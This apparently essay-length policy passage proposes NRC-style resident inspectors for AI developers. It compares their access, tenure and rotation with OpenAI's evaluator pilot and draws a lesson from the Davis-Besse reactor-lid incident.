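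Federal regulations require a nuclear plant to give inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety rules. This is close to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, but nuclear inspectors have it by law and can enter the control room unannounced. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

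The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but it pays the inspectors itself, and a plant cannot dismiss one. Inspectors may not own shares in nuclear companies. The NRC also limits a resident inspector's stay at one site to about seven years, because people who work together for years tend to become friends and share assumptions. The limit is not much shorter because an inspector who moved every year would never learn how a particular plant behaves when something is slightly wrong.

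| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Assessors in OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | Independent evaluators |
| Basis of access | Federal regulation | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Who selects the staff | The regulator | The evaluator, with OpenAI's approval at least for Transluce |
| Length of stay | Up to about seven years | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access to employees | Direct | Restricted for at least some assessors |

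Seven years would be too long at an AI developer, since Anthropic is only about five years old. Two years might be enough for an inspector to learn how the company trains its models without becoming part of the team. If a regulator put two inspectors at each of three developers and moved them every two years, each inspector could serve at all three in six years. The regulator would need to recruit only about one new inspector a year, which even this small field could supply.

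Rotating inspectors would worry AI developers more than it worries power companies. Nuclear plants seldom keep reactor designs secret from one another, but an inspector reassigned from OpenAI to Anthropic would know things about OpenAI's training that Anthropic would pay a great deal to learn. Criminal penalties for disclosure would help, as would a gap between postings, although the regulator would then need more inspectors to cover the same number of sites.

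An inspector could check much of a developer's work without ruling on what a model believes. She could confirm that the developer had preserved the activations from an incident and had run an outside panel's code, unchanged, on the right model. She could also record which analyses the developer tried before publishing one. A panel would want to know, for example, if Anthropic had run the natural language autoencoder on five sets of passages and reported only one. These tasks require technical skill but not a leading researcher's judgment, so the few people with that judgment would be free to serve on the panel.

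Inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage developed. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection that would probably have found the damage earlier. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision. The NRC's managers made the decision, and a limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant would not have applied to them.
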